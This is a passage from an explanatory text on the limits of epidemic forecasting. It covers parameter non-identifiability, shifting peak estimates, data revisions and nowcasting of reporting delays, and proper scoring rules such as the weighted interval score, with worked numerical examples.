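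The end date of the epidemic was still uncertain after the peak had passed. Castro and colleagues refitted the model with data up to 18 April and then up to 9 May. The forecast intervals were narrower, but the counts moved away from the most likely forecast after about two weeks. Their estimates of when active cases would fall below 1,000 spanned about three months, centred on the end of October.

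To test whether bad data were to blame, they generated noise-free counts from their own model and fitted the model to the growth phase. The possible futures still varied widely, and adding more days of data did not always narrow the range, either with these counts or with the real ones. Under the chosen values, confinement would never stop the epidemic, and the fit gave it only a 3 percent chance of doing so. The fit was therefore almost exactly right about whether confinement would work, but it could not predict how large the epidemic would become.

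Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem, in *Limits of Predicting Epidemic Outbreaks*, found that the plain logistic curve is similarly sensitive. They added tiny random errors to it, estimated the date of the peak and repeated this 10,000 times. Even when a curve closely fit the data up to the last observation, its forecast beyond that point could still be inaccurate.

Castro and colleagues ask in their subtitle whether anyone can precisely forecast the turning point and end of a growing epidemic, and they answer, "No, they can't." They rule out only precise forecasts, and accept that forecasts can be reliable in the short term and that a model can give probabilities for different outcomes further ahead.

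### Different epidemics behind the same counts

In the ordinary SIR model, the early growth rate is r = β − γ and the reproduction number is R = β/γ. If β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, cases grow at 0.2 a day and R is 3. If β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2, cases also grow at 0.2 a day, but R is 2. If behaviour does not change, the first epidemic eventually infects 94 percent of the population and the second 80 percent.

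Differences in ascertainment, the share of infections that are reported, widen the gap. In a city of a million people, the first epidemic ends with about 94,000 reported cases if 10 percent of infections are reported, and the second ends with about 8,000 if 1 percent are. The two can still produce the same early counts if they start with suitable numbers of infections, and nobody knows the starting numbers or the share reported.

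Statisticians call a model's parameters non-identifiable when many combinations of their values fit the data about equally well. Roda, Varughese and colleagues (2020), in *Why is it difficult to accurately predict the COVID-19 epidemic?*, consider this the main reason why published predictions for the epidemic in Wuhan varied so widely. Combinations that fitted the confirmed cases about equally well produced different forecasts. Adding detail to the model did not solve the problem. The SEIR model adds to the SIR model a stage for people who have caught the virus but are not yet infectious, but the simpler SIR model represented the case data much better by the Akaike criterion.

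Sauer, Berry and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiability of Infection Model Parameters Early in an Epidemic*, tested how much estimating an epidemic's parameters depends on seeing its peak. They simulated 100 days of an SEIR epidemic and tried to recover its three parameters, starting from 1,000 different guesses. With data from days 50 to 100, more than 95 percent of the attempts came within 0.1 percent of the true values. With data from days 0 to 50, neither this method nor a second, quite different one could determine the parameters. Counts from before the peak essentially reveal only the growth rate, so a forecaster must know two of the three parameters from other sources to calculate the third.

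Real case counts can fail to determine a model's parameters even after the peak. Shayak, Jahedi and Yorke (2026), in *Ambiguity in identifying parameters of an SIR model*, fitted the SIR model to daily cases from New York City's Omicron wave, from 28 November 2021 to 20 February 2022. One good fit had an infectious period of 2.9 days and an R of about 1.5. Another had an implausibly long infectious period of 25.6 days and an R of about 5.5. The two curves are hard to tell apart on a graph, and the second fits slightly better.

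This matters less to a forecaster than it might seem, because the two curves predict nearly the same counts through most of the wave and separate in the tail. Both initially grow at about 0.17 a day, but cases end up halving every five days in the first fit and every 18 days in the second. Shayak and colleagues prove that with perfect data, the ratio of the final rate of decline to the initial rate of growth would determine R, but early in an outbreak the final decline has not happened yet.

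In *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting*, Liyanage, Chowell and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion about growth curves such as the Richards and the generalized logistic. They show mathematically that perfect data determine the curves' parameters, and they report that the estimates remain reliable with noisy data from mpox, COVID-19 and Ebola outbreaks. But their mpox series, like the one in the earlier fit by Chowell and colleagues, came from an epidemic that was nearly over.

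The results of the noise test also look too stable. The estimated final size for mpox stayed within two cases of 29,000 when the noise was reportedly 20 percent. Independent errors of 20 percent in 32 weekly counts would shift their sum by several percent, which suggests that the simulated noise was much smaller than stated.

### Predicted peaks that move as data arrive

If early counts do not determine the peak, its predicted date should change as new counts come in. Martinez, Aragon and Nunes (2020) tested this in *Long-term forecasts of the COVID-19 epidemic* by fitting the Richards curve to all cases up to 8 July 2020 in two Brazilian states. The fit was close in both. For São Paulo, the curve predicted a peak on 28 August and 2,276,152 cases by the end of the epidemic. For Ceará, it gave a peak on 16 June, which had already passed, and a final total of 221,367 cases. Martinez and colleagues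 call these figures mathematically correct but "highly unrealistic".

Martinez and colleagues then refitted the curve to series that ended on different dates between 14 April and 8 July. The estimated peak date and final size both varied widely. The estimates of Ceará's final size varied so much that they were plotted on a logarithmic scale. Reported cases dipped in both states around 28 May, probably because of delays in diagnosis or notification, and a forecast made then showed the peak as near. Ceará's counts then jumped, and the forecast of 10 June was more pessimistic than the one of 29 June.

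Martinez and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Faranda and colleagues replaced only the last data point for the United Kingdom, France and Italy with a random number. The projected curves changed greatly.

Estimates settle once an outbreak has passed its peak. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* refitted a Richards curve every two days to the second wave of SARS in the Toronto area in 2003. The wave's turning point was 24 May. With data to 25 May, the curve predicted a final total of 223 cases, with an interval of 200 to 247. Four days later the prediction was 271, and from 2 June it stayed close to 249. The method could detect turning points 5 to 10 days after they occurred, which is useful for deciding whether control measures are working but too late to forecast the peak.

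### False precision from cumulative counts

Martinez and colleagues, like many other forecasters, fitted their curve to cumulative cases with ordinary least squares, which makes it harder to see how uncertain a forecast is. Least squares treats the errors in the data points as independent, but errors in cumulative counts carry over. If a laboratory wrongly adds 50 cases in week 3, the total for that week and every later week is 50 too high until someone corrects it. Even if the errors in weekly counts are independent and equally large, the errors in the totals for weeks 8 and 9 have a correlation of 0.94. Least squares therefore treats the week 9 total as new evidence even though it mostly repeats the week 8 total.

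In *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) simulated 39 weeks of an outbreak 500 times at each of three noise levels, using a model that included chance. They then fitted a deterministic model, which leaves chance out, to the weekly counts and separately to the cumulative counts. Both fits gave estimates of R that were about right on average. But with cumulative counts, the 99 percent confidence intervals contained the true R only about 25 percent of the time.

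Besides the carried-over errors, King and colleagues give two reasons why the intervals around these forecasts are too narrow. Adding up counts smooths them, so the fit underestimates the noise. A deterministic model also leaves out chance events in the epidemic, so its intervals widen too slowly as the horizon lengthens. When they forecast the Ebola epidemic in Sierra Leone, a model that included chance events, fitted to the weekly counts, gave a far wider range than a deterministic model fitted to the cumulative totals. They advise against ever fitting a model to cumulative counts.

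Published work on that epidemic shows the same pattern as the simulations. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, a review, compared 16 estimates of R for single countries. The typical interval was about 85 percent narrower in models that used cumulative counts. The choice of data may not explain the whole difference, because the estimates came from different research groups and models. Modellers can easily avoid this error by using weekly counts instead, which are usually available.

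### Chance and public response

Correct forecast intervals would still be wide early in an outbreak, because chance matters a great deal when few people are infected. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* considers outbreaks that will die out on their own and assumes the forecaster knows every parameter. Even then, the standard deviation of the final size is larger than its average when R is above about 0.41.

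This kind of randomness soon averages out as an epidemic grows. If R is 2.5, an outbreak that starts with one infected person has a 40 percent chance of dying out by itself. With ten infected people, the chance is about one in 10,000.

Changes that affect everyone at once don't average out. In *Epidemic Forecast Follies*, Krapivsky and Redner simulated an epidemic that starts with one infected person and R = 2.5. After each incubation period, public health measures multiply R by a random number between 0.9 and 1, and the epidemic ends when R reaches 1. In five million runs, the most common length was about 18 periods and the most common size was about 10,000 infections, but some epidemics infected only a few thousand people and others more than 10 million. When the random number was between 0.95 and 1, the typical epidemic lasted twice as long and infected 7,000 times as many people.

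In another version, people relax when R falls below 1 and take precautions again when it rises above 1. Epidemics then typically infect between 10,000 and 100 million people. Krapivsky and Redner say their model has little connection to how epidemics actually spread, and it puts no limit on the population, so these sizes are not realistic. But it does show how much a forecast can depend on decisions people have yet to make, because early counts are the same whether the public later tires of restrictions or keeps to them.

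### Permutation entropy

A well-known study, *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks* (Scarpino and Petri, 2019), seems to conflict with this, because it concluded that single outbreaks should usually be predictable. Scarpino and Petri analysed more than 25 years of weekly counts from American states for nine diseases: chlamydia, dengue, gonorrhea, hepatitis A, influenza, measles, mumps, polio and whooping cough. They used permutation entropy, which measures how varied the ups and downs in a series are, and did not make forecasts.

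To calculate it, the analyst takes a few successive counts and notes only their order. The counts 120, 150 and 180 form the pattern low, middle, high, as do 3, 40 and 9,000. Three different counts can appear in six orders, and d counts in d! orders. If p_i is the share of the series that shows pattern i, the normalised entropy is

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i / ln(d!),

and predictability is 1 − H. A series that always rises has one pattern and a predictability of 1. Pure noise shows all six patterns equally often and scores 0. If two of the six patterns each appear half the time, the score is about 0.61.

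Scarpino and Petri calculated this score for time series of different lengths. Most of the diseases scored high over periods typical of a single outbreak, but the score fell for all nine as the series grew longer. A longer series should not reduce predictability if the process has fixed rules, so they infer that the rules change as vaccination spreads, people travel differently and the disease reaches new parts of the social network.

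Their evidence includes measles, which became less predictable after vaccination began. They argue that the fall in cases cannot explain this, because permutation entropy uses only the order of the counts, not their size. But smaller counts are relatively noisier, and noise changes their order. *Predictability limit of partially observed systems* later found, for eight of the same diseases, that observing a smaller share of the reported infections also lowers predictability, so smaller counts may explain part of the change in measles. The finding also means that an outbreak is harder to forecast when a smaller share of infections is counted, even if that share stays constant.

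The high scores for single outbreaks are compatible with Castro and colleagues' findings. In the two logistic outbreaks at the start of this section, new cases rise every day until about day 35, so both have a predictability of 1 up to then, although one ends up ten times as large as the other. Permutation entropy can show that the next count will probably be higher than the last, but not how much higher or when the rise will stop. Scarpino and Petri got similar results with a version that partly accounts for the size of the changes, but that version also describes patterns in past counts and does not test a forecast of the peak.

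Both studies found that more data do not always help. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting from wastewater, cites a drop in predictability when the past series is longer than 10 to 16 weeks as a reason to be wary of long histories. Forecasters who mistake that length for a forecast horizon would badly overestimate how far ahead they can predict from case counts.

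## How published counts change after the forecast is made

Case counts keep changing after publication. The 1987 figure behind Bregman and Langmuir's AIDS projection, for example, later rose by almost half. The newest counts usually change the most, and they are the ones a forecaster most needs to tell whether the epidemic is growing or shrinking.

### Why agencies revise their figures

Most revisions come from late reports. If a case from Monday reaches the agency on Thursday, Monday's count goes up three days after it was first published. A laboratory that clears a backlog can add cases to many past days at once. Holidays also delay reports because offices close.

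Late reports only add cases, but other corrections can remove them. An agency may find that it counted someone twice, or a hospital may decide that a patient's infection had nothing to do with the admission. *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) reports that the German state of Bremen deleted some COVID-19 hospitalisations from its record in January 2022, presumably because the original reports were wrong.

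An agency can also change what it counts. In late April 2020 the United Kingdom added deaths in care homes to its count of COVID-19 deaths. *COVID-19 short-term forecasts* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2020) notes that two international datasets handled the change differently. Johns Hopkins University revised the whole history, so the three researchers could no longer compare their earlier forecasts with the outcomes. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control changed only the latest figure, which left a jump in the series.

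### Hubei's jump of 12 February 2020

The Chinese province of Hubei, then the centre of the COVID-19 outbreak, reported 14,840 new cases for 12 February 2020. Hubei had too few laboratory test kits and had just begun to count suspected patients as confirmed cases if a CT scan showed signs of pneumonia. Xinhua's *China's Hubei reports jump in new cases of COVID-19* (2020) explains that 13,332 of the new cases were "clinically diagnosed" in this way; the other 1,508 met the old definition. Fortune (2020) reported that the province's total rose by 45 percent in a day.

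The jump was partly a backlog. According to *Recent media*, a page from the University of Hong Kong's School of Public Health, some of the patients had been diagnosed days or weeks earlier but only now qualified as cases. WHO asked China when these cases had occurred and left them out of its own figures, which kept a constant definition and so did not jump. WHO's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) for 13 February lists 1,820 new laboratory-confirmed cases in China, and WHO counted 1,998 the next day.

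A week later China dropped the wider definition. Hubei reported 349 new cases for 19 February, down from nearly 1,700 the day before, although its capital, Wuhan, alone reported 615 (National Health Commission, 2020). The rest of the province must have reported a net total of minus 266, because officials were subtracting patients they had already counted. Malaysiakini's *Hubei province revises Feb 19 new cases tally to 775* reports that on 21 February officials decided the subtraction had been a mistake and put the cases back. CGTN's *Hubei revises February 19 new confirmed coronavirus cases to 775* (2020) also gives the new total of 775, more than twice the original figure. A forecaster fitting a curve to the published series would have seen a surge in cases on 13 February and a collapse on 20 February.

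Smaller changes in definition can also distort a growth rate and are harder to notice. China issued seven versions of its case definition during the first wave, and HKU School of Public Health's *Scientific research* summarises a study of their effects. The definitions mostly became broader, so a larger share of infections became confirmed cases. If the fifth version had been used from the start, with enough tests, China would have confirmed more than 230,000 cases. The study, *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve*, warns that growth rates, doubling times and reproduction numbers are biased unless the analyst allows for such changes. If the share of infections counted doubles over two weeks because of a broader definition, the apparent growth rate rises by ln 2 / 14, or about 0.05 a day.

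### Vintages and the reporting triangle

Because counts change, each one needs two dates, so y_t^(s) denotes the count for day t as published on day s. This notation is close to that of Guan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) in *Improving Epidemic Analyses with Privacy-Preserving Integration of Sensitive Data*. In Hubei, the count for 19 February was 349 as published on 20 February and 775 as published on 21 February. The whole series as it stood on day s, from y_1^(s) to y_s^(s), is called a data vintage. Once most revisions are in, the series is called consolidated data. A forecaster working on day s has only vintage s, even if someone later judges the forecast against a different vintage.

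Suppose that an area has exactly 100 cases every day. The health office receives 40 percent of the reports by the end of the same day, 70 percent by the end of the next day, 90 percent a day later and all of them after three days. On the evening of day 10, its records look like this:

| Day of the cases (t) | Count that evening, y_t^(t) | One day later, y_t^(t+1) | Two days later, y_t^(t+2) | Three days later, y_t^(t+3) |
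|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 40 | 70 | 90 | 100 |
| 8 | 40 | 70 | 90 | ? |
| 9 | 40 | 70 | ? | ? |
| 10 | 40 | ? | ? | ? |

Statisticians call this table a reporting triangle, after the shape of the known entries. The question marks stand for counts that depend on reports still to come. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) describes nowcasting as trying to fill in these missing counts and turn the triangle into a square.

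### A decline that never happened

The latest published count for each day is the last number in its row. For days 7 to 10, these counts are 100, 90, 70 and 40. An exponential curve fitted to their logarithms has a growth rate of −0.30 a day, meaning cases halve every 2.3 days. Extended for a week, the curve predicts about six cases a day, although the true number is still 100.

A bell curve fitted to the same four counts peaks on day 7. On day 11 the latest counts are again 100, 90, 70 and 40, and the fitted peak moves to day 8. A forecaster who repeated the fit every day could find each time that the epidemic had peaked three days earlier. In *Nowcasting Covid-19 statistics reported with delay*, a study of Swedish data, Altmejd, Rocklöv and Wallin (2020) call this "a dangerous illusion of an always improving outlook."

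Reporting delays can also hide real growth. If cases rose from 100 yesterday to 150 today, but only 70 of yesterday's cases and 60 of today's had been reported so far, the published counts would fall from 70 to 60.

Dropping the last three days, as Gostic and colleagues suggest, removes the false decline. But a forecast for a week from today then has to extend ten days beyond the data, and the forecaster gives up the most recent evidence about growth.

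### How nowcasting fills in the triangle

The simplest nowcasting method is the chain ladder, which comes from insurance, where actuaries use it to estimate claims that customers have not yet filed. Johnson, Tang and colleagues adapted it for health departments in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (2025) and published free software called baselinenowcast.

The forecaster first estimates the delay distribution. Let q_d be the share of a day's cases that are reported within d days. If the forecaster has enough old days with complete counts, q_d is the sum of their counts after d days divided by the sum of their final counts. The chain ladder also uses the incomplete days, by comparing neighbouring columns of the triangle. In the example, the counts for days 7 to 9 grow from 120 to 210 between the first column and the second, a factor of 1.75. The next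 two factors are 180/140, or about 1.29, and 100/90, or about 1.11. The product of all three is 2.5, so q_0 is 1/2.5, or 40 percent.

The next step is to divide each recent count by the share expected to have arrived:

estimated final count for day t = y_t^(s) / q_(s−t).

This gives 100/1, 90/0.9, 70/0.7 and 40/0.4. All four equal 100, and the false decline disappears.

If no reports have arrived yet for a day, dividing by q gives an estimate of zero, however many cases are still to be reported. The software therefore adds 1 − q to the count before dividing. With q = 0.4, zero reports then give an estimate of 1.5 cases. When counts are large, the addition makes almost no difference. Downward corrections can also leave negative entries in the triangle, which the software spreads over neighbouring cells before it starts.

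The corrected figures are less certain than the old ones, and a forecast has to account for that uncertainty. Dividing by 0.4 multiplies any chance variation in the count by 2.5. Even if q is known exactly and each report arrives independently, 40 reports on the first evening are compatible with a final count of roughly 80 to 130. For the day with 90 reports, the range is about 94 to 107.

Actual delays vary more than this, so Johnson and colleagues estimate the uncertainty from past nowcast errors. For a series of earlier dates, their software hides every report that arrived afterwards, makes a nowcast, and compares the predicted number of late reports with the number that arrived. The size of these errors sets the spread of a probability distribution for the reports still missing. The software draws many possible values from this distribution and adds each to the reports already received.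 A forecaster can fit a curve to each completed series, and the resulting prediction interval will include uncertainty about current counts as well as future ones.

For German COVID-19 hospitalisations, the method's 95 percent intervals contained 96 percent of the later figures. But the delay estimates have to come from the same group of patients as the counts. When Johnson and colleagues applied national delay estimates to children under five, whose reports arrived faster than average, the error more than doubled. Estimating delays separately for each weekday reduced the error by about 7 percent.

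Public health agencies in Massachusetts, the Netherlands and elsewhere publish nowcasts, but Johnson and colleagues say that most agencies still show uncorrected counts or leave out the latest dates.

### When the delays themselves change

Dividing a day's reports by the share that usually arrives the same day gives the right count only if reports keep arriving at the usual speed. Suppose day 10 has 100 cases, but only 30 percent are reported that day instead of the usual 40. The forecaster divides the 30 reports by 0.4 and gets 75. The series now reads 100, 100, 100 and 75, so a false fall of a quarter remains. If reporting had sped up to 50 percent, the corrected count would be 125, a false rise. The forecaster cannot tell from that evening's count alone whether cases fell or reporting slowed, because 30 reports could come from 75 cases at the usual speed or from 100 at the slower one.

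Delays are especially likely to lengthen when cases are rising fast and staff are overworked. When COVID-19 overwhelmed hospitals in Saxony in November 2021, there was a sudden drop in the share of hospitalisations reported promptly. After that, most of the models Wolffram and colleagues were comparing gave estimates that were too low. The researchers put a warning on their website, but they had learned of the problem from sources other than the data.

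Holidays can make a nowcast too low or too high. After the Easter weekend of 2022, unusually few German reports had arrived, and the combined nowcast for Tuesday, 19 April, was far too low. Schienle (2026) found that the Christmas break made some German nowcasts too high in early January 2025. One plausible reason is that the models were fitted to data with long holiday delays and still corrected for those delays after offices reopened.

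Günther, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria*, allow the distribution of reporting delays to change over time and to differ by weekday. This helps with gradual changes and weekday patterns. A sudden change still takes some days to detect, because the forecaster can't tell how late the reports are until they arrive.

### A Bayesian method

The chain ladder treats each day's cases separately, although this week's patients infect many of next week's. McGough, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing*, use that link in a method called NobBS. It is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from assumptions stated as probabilities and updates them with data. The expected number of cases from week t that arrive d weeks late is

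exp(a_t) × p_d,

where exp(a_t) is the expected total for week t and p_d is the share of cases with that delay. The starting assumption is that a_t will be close to a_(t−1). The computer then estimates the weekly totals and the delays together. If almost no reports have arrived for the current week, the estimate stays near last week's level, and as reports come in they count for more. The result is a probability distribution for each week's final count.

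McGough and colleagues tested the nowcasting method NobBS on 989 weeks of dengue in Puerto Rico and 170 weeks of influenza-like illness in the United States. On average, only 4 percent of dengue cases entered the record in the week they began, compared with 82 percent of influenza-like illness cases. The nowcasts were more accurate for influenza-like illness, which had a smaller share of cases left to estimate. The typical error was about 60 percent of the true count for dengue and 7 percent for influenza-like illness. The 95 percent intervals contained the final count in 87 percent of the dengue weeks and all of the influenza-like illness weeks.

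An older Bayesian method that models only the delays could not estimate cases for 45 percent of the dengue weeks because no reports had arrived yet. In the remaining weeks, its typical error was more than twice that of NobBS. For influenza-like illness, its central estimates were slightly better than those of NobBS, but its 95 percent intervals were so narrow that none contained the final count.

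Assuming that successive weeks are alike pulls the estimate towards the previous level when an epidemic is growing or shrinking quickly. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* tested a similar assumption and found biased nowcasts. A more flexible version that follows trends reduced the bias, but a little remained during exponential growth and decline.

Users also have to decide how much history to use when estimating reporting delays. A longer record gives steadier estimates, but they adapt more slowly when the delays change. New York City's health department ran NobBS during the first COVID-19 wave in 2020, when half of the reports arrived within two days. *Nowcasting for Real-Time COVID-19 Tracking in New York City* found that using the latest two weeks of data gave smaller errors and better coverage than using three.

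### Eight models for German hospitalisations

Most tests of nowcasting use old data, without deadlines or surprises. Wolffram and colleagues instead published an evaluation plan, then collected nowcasts from eight teams every day from 22 November 2021 to 29 April 2022. Each day, the teams estimated the final figure for that day and each of the previous 28 days. Six teams were academic, one came from Germany's public health institute and one from the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*.

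The German figure keeps changing for an unusually long time. It counts people hospitalised with COVID-19 by the date a health office registered their positive test. If someone's test is registered on Monday and they enter hospital two weeks later, Monday's figure goes up. *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts*, a follow-up study, calls the definition "somewhat unintuitive". The figure published on the day itself included 50 to 60 percent of the eventual hospitalisations. After two weeks it included about 85 percent, and after 70 days more than 3 percent were still missing.

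In late 2021 Germany tied its COVID-19 restrictions to the hospitalisation rate, with thresholds of 3, 6 and 9 per 100,000 people. Officials used the value first published for each day and ignored later revisions. This rule is simple, and it allows fair comparisons between days as long as the first value always includes the same share of hospitalisations. Comparisons between states are less fair because that share varied, from less than 50 percent in Saxony to more than 75 percent in Bremen. A first value of 3 would typically end up above 6 in Saxony but below 4 in Bremen.

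Wolffram and colleagues scored the nowcasts with the weighted interval score, an error measure that accounts for both the central estimate and the intervals. Most models had roughly 80 percent less error than the uncorrected figures, and the best, from the Technical University of Ilmenau, had about 90 percent less. The uncorrected figures are a weak baseline, since anyone who knows about the delays would distrust them. Still, in examples from December, February and April, the uncorrected figures appeared to decline while the nowcasts correctly showed quite different trends.

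The intervals were too narrow for almost every model, and most estimates for dates two weeks back were also slightly too low. Most teams had assumed that no report would take longer than about 40 days. The Ilmenau team allowed 84 days and also used the number of positive tests, which the other models did not. Including test counts improved its estimates overall but made them too high in January 2022, when the Omicron variant spread and a smaller share of infected people went to hospital.

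A simple chain-ladder model from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology narrowly had the best overall score across the German states. Its central estimates were not especially accurate because it ignored differences between weekdays, but its intervals and those of the Ilmenau team's model, both based on past errors, were the most reliable. Johnson and colleagues later found a programming error in the Karlsruhe model, and correcting it reduced the model's national error by about 12 percent.

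An ensemble that averaged all the models gave the best national estimate for the most recent days. But a single bad model can distort an average, as happened on 20 April 2022, just after Easter, when one model produced an implausibly wide interval for Lower Saxony. A second ensemble, which used the median of the models, was unaffected.

### New Zealand's winter of 2025

All these methods need a record of how past counts changed after publication. New Zealand did not have one when it began weekly analyses of respiratory disease in 2025. Plank, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand*, describe the 15 reports they produced between June and October. They fitted a smooth curve to each week's data and later compared these real-time estimates with a curve fitted to the data available on 23 October.

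Much as in the example of 100 cases a day, officials regularly raised the latest week's COVID-19 case counts in the following update, so the real-time estimates tended to be too low. In late July, the estimates made cases appear to be falling faster than they were. The error was modest, and the intervals around the real-time and end-of-season estimates overlapped.

For COVID-19 hospital admissions, the real-time estimates were higher than the end-of-season ones in most of the 15 rounds. Officials first classified admissions from a fast database that included probable cases. Later they used the hospitals' final clinical coding, which could arrive up to 21 days after the end of the month in which a patient went home. They added some admissions late, removed others that turned out to have a different cause, and often revised the same day's figure in several rounds. Plank and colleagues think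 these revisions probably explain the high estimates.

The influenza and RSV (respiratory syncytial virus) data support this explanation. They came from four Auckland hospitals, and officials revised each day's figure at most once. The real-time estimates were closer to the final ones than they were for COVID-19. The largest gaps were near the peaks, where the fitted curves kept rising for too long even though the data were stable. The comparison covers only one season, and the influenza and RSV series covered a different area from the COVID-19 series.

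Despite the revisions, the 95 percent intervals for forecasts up to 28 days ahead contained 97.7 percent of the later counts of COVID-19 admissions. However, Plank and colleagues consider the intervals somewhat too wide, and the errors were larger for admissions than for cases.

An ordinary nowcast would probably have made the admission estimates worse, because it expects only late additions and so raises recent counts, which were already too high. Plank and colleagues propose using the 15 versions of the data they now have to estimate the probability that a count of m published s days after the event will end up as n. Since n can be smaller than m, this would allow for removals as well as late reports. They could not do this before the 2025 season because they had only one version of the data from earlier years.

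## Scoring a forecast against later data

Revisions also change the later counts used to score a forecast, so anyone scoring one has to decide which published figure to treat as the outcome.

### Which figure counts as the outcome

Washington state first reported 43 influenza admissions for the week to 7 October 2023 and later cut the figure to 4, according to *Flusion* (2024), a paper on an influenza forecasting model. A forecast of 5 admissions was 38 too low against the first figure but only 1 too high against the revised one. Most revisions are much smaller but can still matter. In January 2015 officials put the share of doctor's visits for influenza-like illness in one American region at 6.2 percent, then at 5.6 and finally at 5.0. *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting* gives these figures and notes that revisions can move a season's peak to a different week even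 after the peak seems to have passed.

The scorer has to choose the publication date s in y_t^(s). The first published figure makes sense when decisions depend on it, as Germany's COVID-19 restrictions did. The figure published after a fixed delay, say 40 days, gives late reports the same time to arrive for every date. Consolidated data come closest to what happened. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (Ahmed, 2026), a proposal for forecasting economic data, points out that the model that best predicts first figures may not be the best at predicting later ones.

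The German nowcasts show how much the choice of outcome data can matter. Wolffram and colleagues published a plan to score them against the data as of 8 August 2022. Most models had predicted too few hospitalisations, so their scores got worse with each later version of the data. The Ilmenau model tended to predict too many. Its scores improved at first and then held steady, so its lead grew. When the researchers counted only hospitalisations reported within 40 days, and shortened the Ilmenau model's maximum delay to match, its lead disappeared and the ensembles did best.

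Wolffram and colleagues used their planned rule for the main results but later thought the 40-day rule might have been better. The planned rule allowed 259 days for late reports to accumulate for the first date in the study, but only 100 days for the last. A later paper, *On the assessment of the ability of measurements, nowcasts, and forecasts*, scores the same nowcasts against the data as of 8 February 2024, so its errors are not directly comparable with the original ones.

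If researchers choose which version of the data to score against after seeing the forecasts, they can pick one that makes their own model win. Forecasters also need to know the version beforehand, because a good forecast of the first published figure may be a bad forecast of the final one. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* reports that the organisers of the CDC's 2015–16 influenza challenge settled in advance on the data published for the week ending 16 July 2016. Consolidated data can be fair to score against, but a retrospective forecast that starts from them uses revisions that were not available at the time, a mistake that Bracher and Funk (2026) describe in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*.

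### Proper scoring rules

A good scoring rule gives forecasters no reason to report anything except what they believe. Statisticians call such a rule proper, meaning that honest probabilities get the best score on average.

The CDC's influenza challenge used a rule that failed this test. To give credit for near misses, it added up the probabilities that a forecaster had given to the correct week and the weeks on either side, then took the logarithm. Suppose a forecaster thinks the peak is equally likely to come in week 9, 10 or 11. The honest forecast, one third for each, scores ln 1 = 0 if the peak comes in week 10, but only ln(2/3), or about −0.41, if it comes in week 9 or 11. Claiming to be certain of week 10 would score 0, the best possible score, in all three cases, so the forecaster can expect a better score by overstating their certainty.

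The ordinary logarithmic score, which counts only the probability given to the correct outcome, is proper, but it is minus infinity if the forecaster gave that outcome zero probability. The challenge replaced any score below −10 with −10, which made the score improper again, as Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) note in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. The logarithmic score also needs a probability for every possible outcome, but most COVID-19 forecasters published a median and some intervals.

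### The interval score

For forecasts in that form, Bracher and colleagues recommend scores built from the interval score. For an interval from l to u that should contain the count y with probability 1 − α, the interval score is

IS = (u − l), plus (2/α)(l − y) if y is below l, or plus (2/α)(y − u) if y is above u.

The interval score adds the width of the forecast interval to a penalty that applies when the observed count falls outside it. The penalty grows with the distance between the count and the nearest end of the interval. Lower scores are better.

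The factor 2/α makes the score proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the interval they believe. Suppose a forecaster considers raising the upper limit of a 95 percent interval by one case. Here α is 0.05, so 2/α is 40. The change always adds 1 point to the penalty for width, but it removes 40 points whenever the count is above the original limit. Raising the limit therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of such a count is greater than 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent. The same holds at the lower end, so the best interval leaves out 2.5 percent on each side.

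The weighted interval score (WIS) combines several intervals with the median m:

WIS = [½·|y − m| + Σ (α_k/2)·IS_k] / (K + ½),

where K is the number of intervals and the sum runs over all of them. The American COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a platform that collects time-stamped forecasts from many teams in one format and scores them, uses 11 intervals. Two are enough for an example.

Suppose the later count is 240. Forecast A had a median of 100, a 50 percent interval from 80 to 130 and a 95 percent interval from 50 to 220. Baseline B had a median of 90, a 50 percent interval from 70 to 110 and a 95 percent interval from 30 to 150.

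| | Forecast A | Baseline B |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.5 × 140 = 70 | 0.5 × 150 = 75 |
| 50% interval | 0.25 × (50 + 4 × 110) = 122.5 | 0.25 × (40 + 4 × 130) = 140 |
| 95% interval | 0.025 × (170 + 40 × 20) = 24.25 | 0.025 × (120 + 40 × 90) = 93 |
| Sum | 216.75 | 308 |
| WIS (sum divided by 2.5) | 86.7 | 123.2 |

The relative WIS is A's score divided by B's, or 0.70, so A had 30 percent less error. Both forecasts' 95 percent intervals missed the count, A's by 20 cases and B's by 90. Of A's 86.7 points, 6.7 come from the width of its intervals and 80 from predicting too few cases. B's score includes 5.2 points for width and 118 for underprediction.

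The WIS is in the same units as the counts. For a forecast that is only a single number, the WIS equals the absolute error, so a forecast of 100 would have scored 140. The ranking can also depend on the version of the data. If the first published figure had been 95 and late reports had raised it to 240, A would have scored worse than B against the first figure, 7.7 to 6.2.

Unlike the logarithmic score, the WIS depends on how far the forecast was from the outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts for a count that turned out to be 190, one with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, the other with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The first is slightly better on the logarithmic score, because its wider spread made 190 less implausible. The second is better on the WIS, with 87.8 against 103.9 (lower is better), because its values were generally closer to 190. A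 hospital that prepared for the 95th percentile would have had 118 beds under the first forecast and 128 under the second, which is still far too few but more useful. If one bad miss would be very harmful, Bracher and colleagues think the logarithmic score may be the better choice.

### Coverage and width

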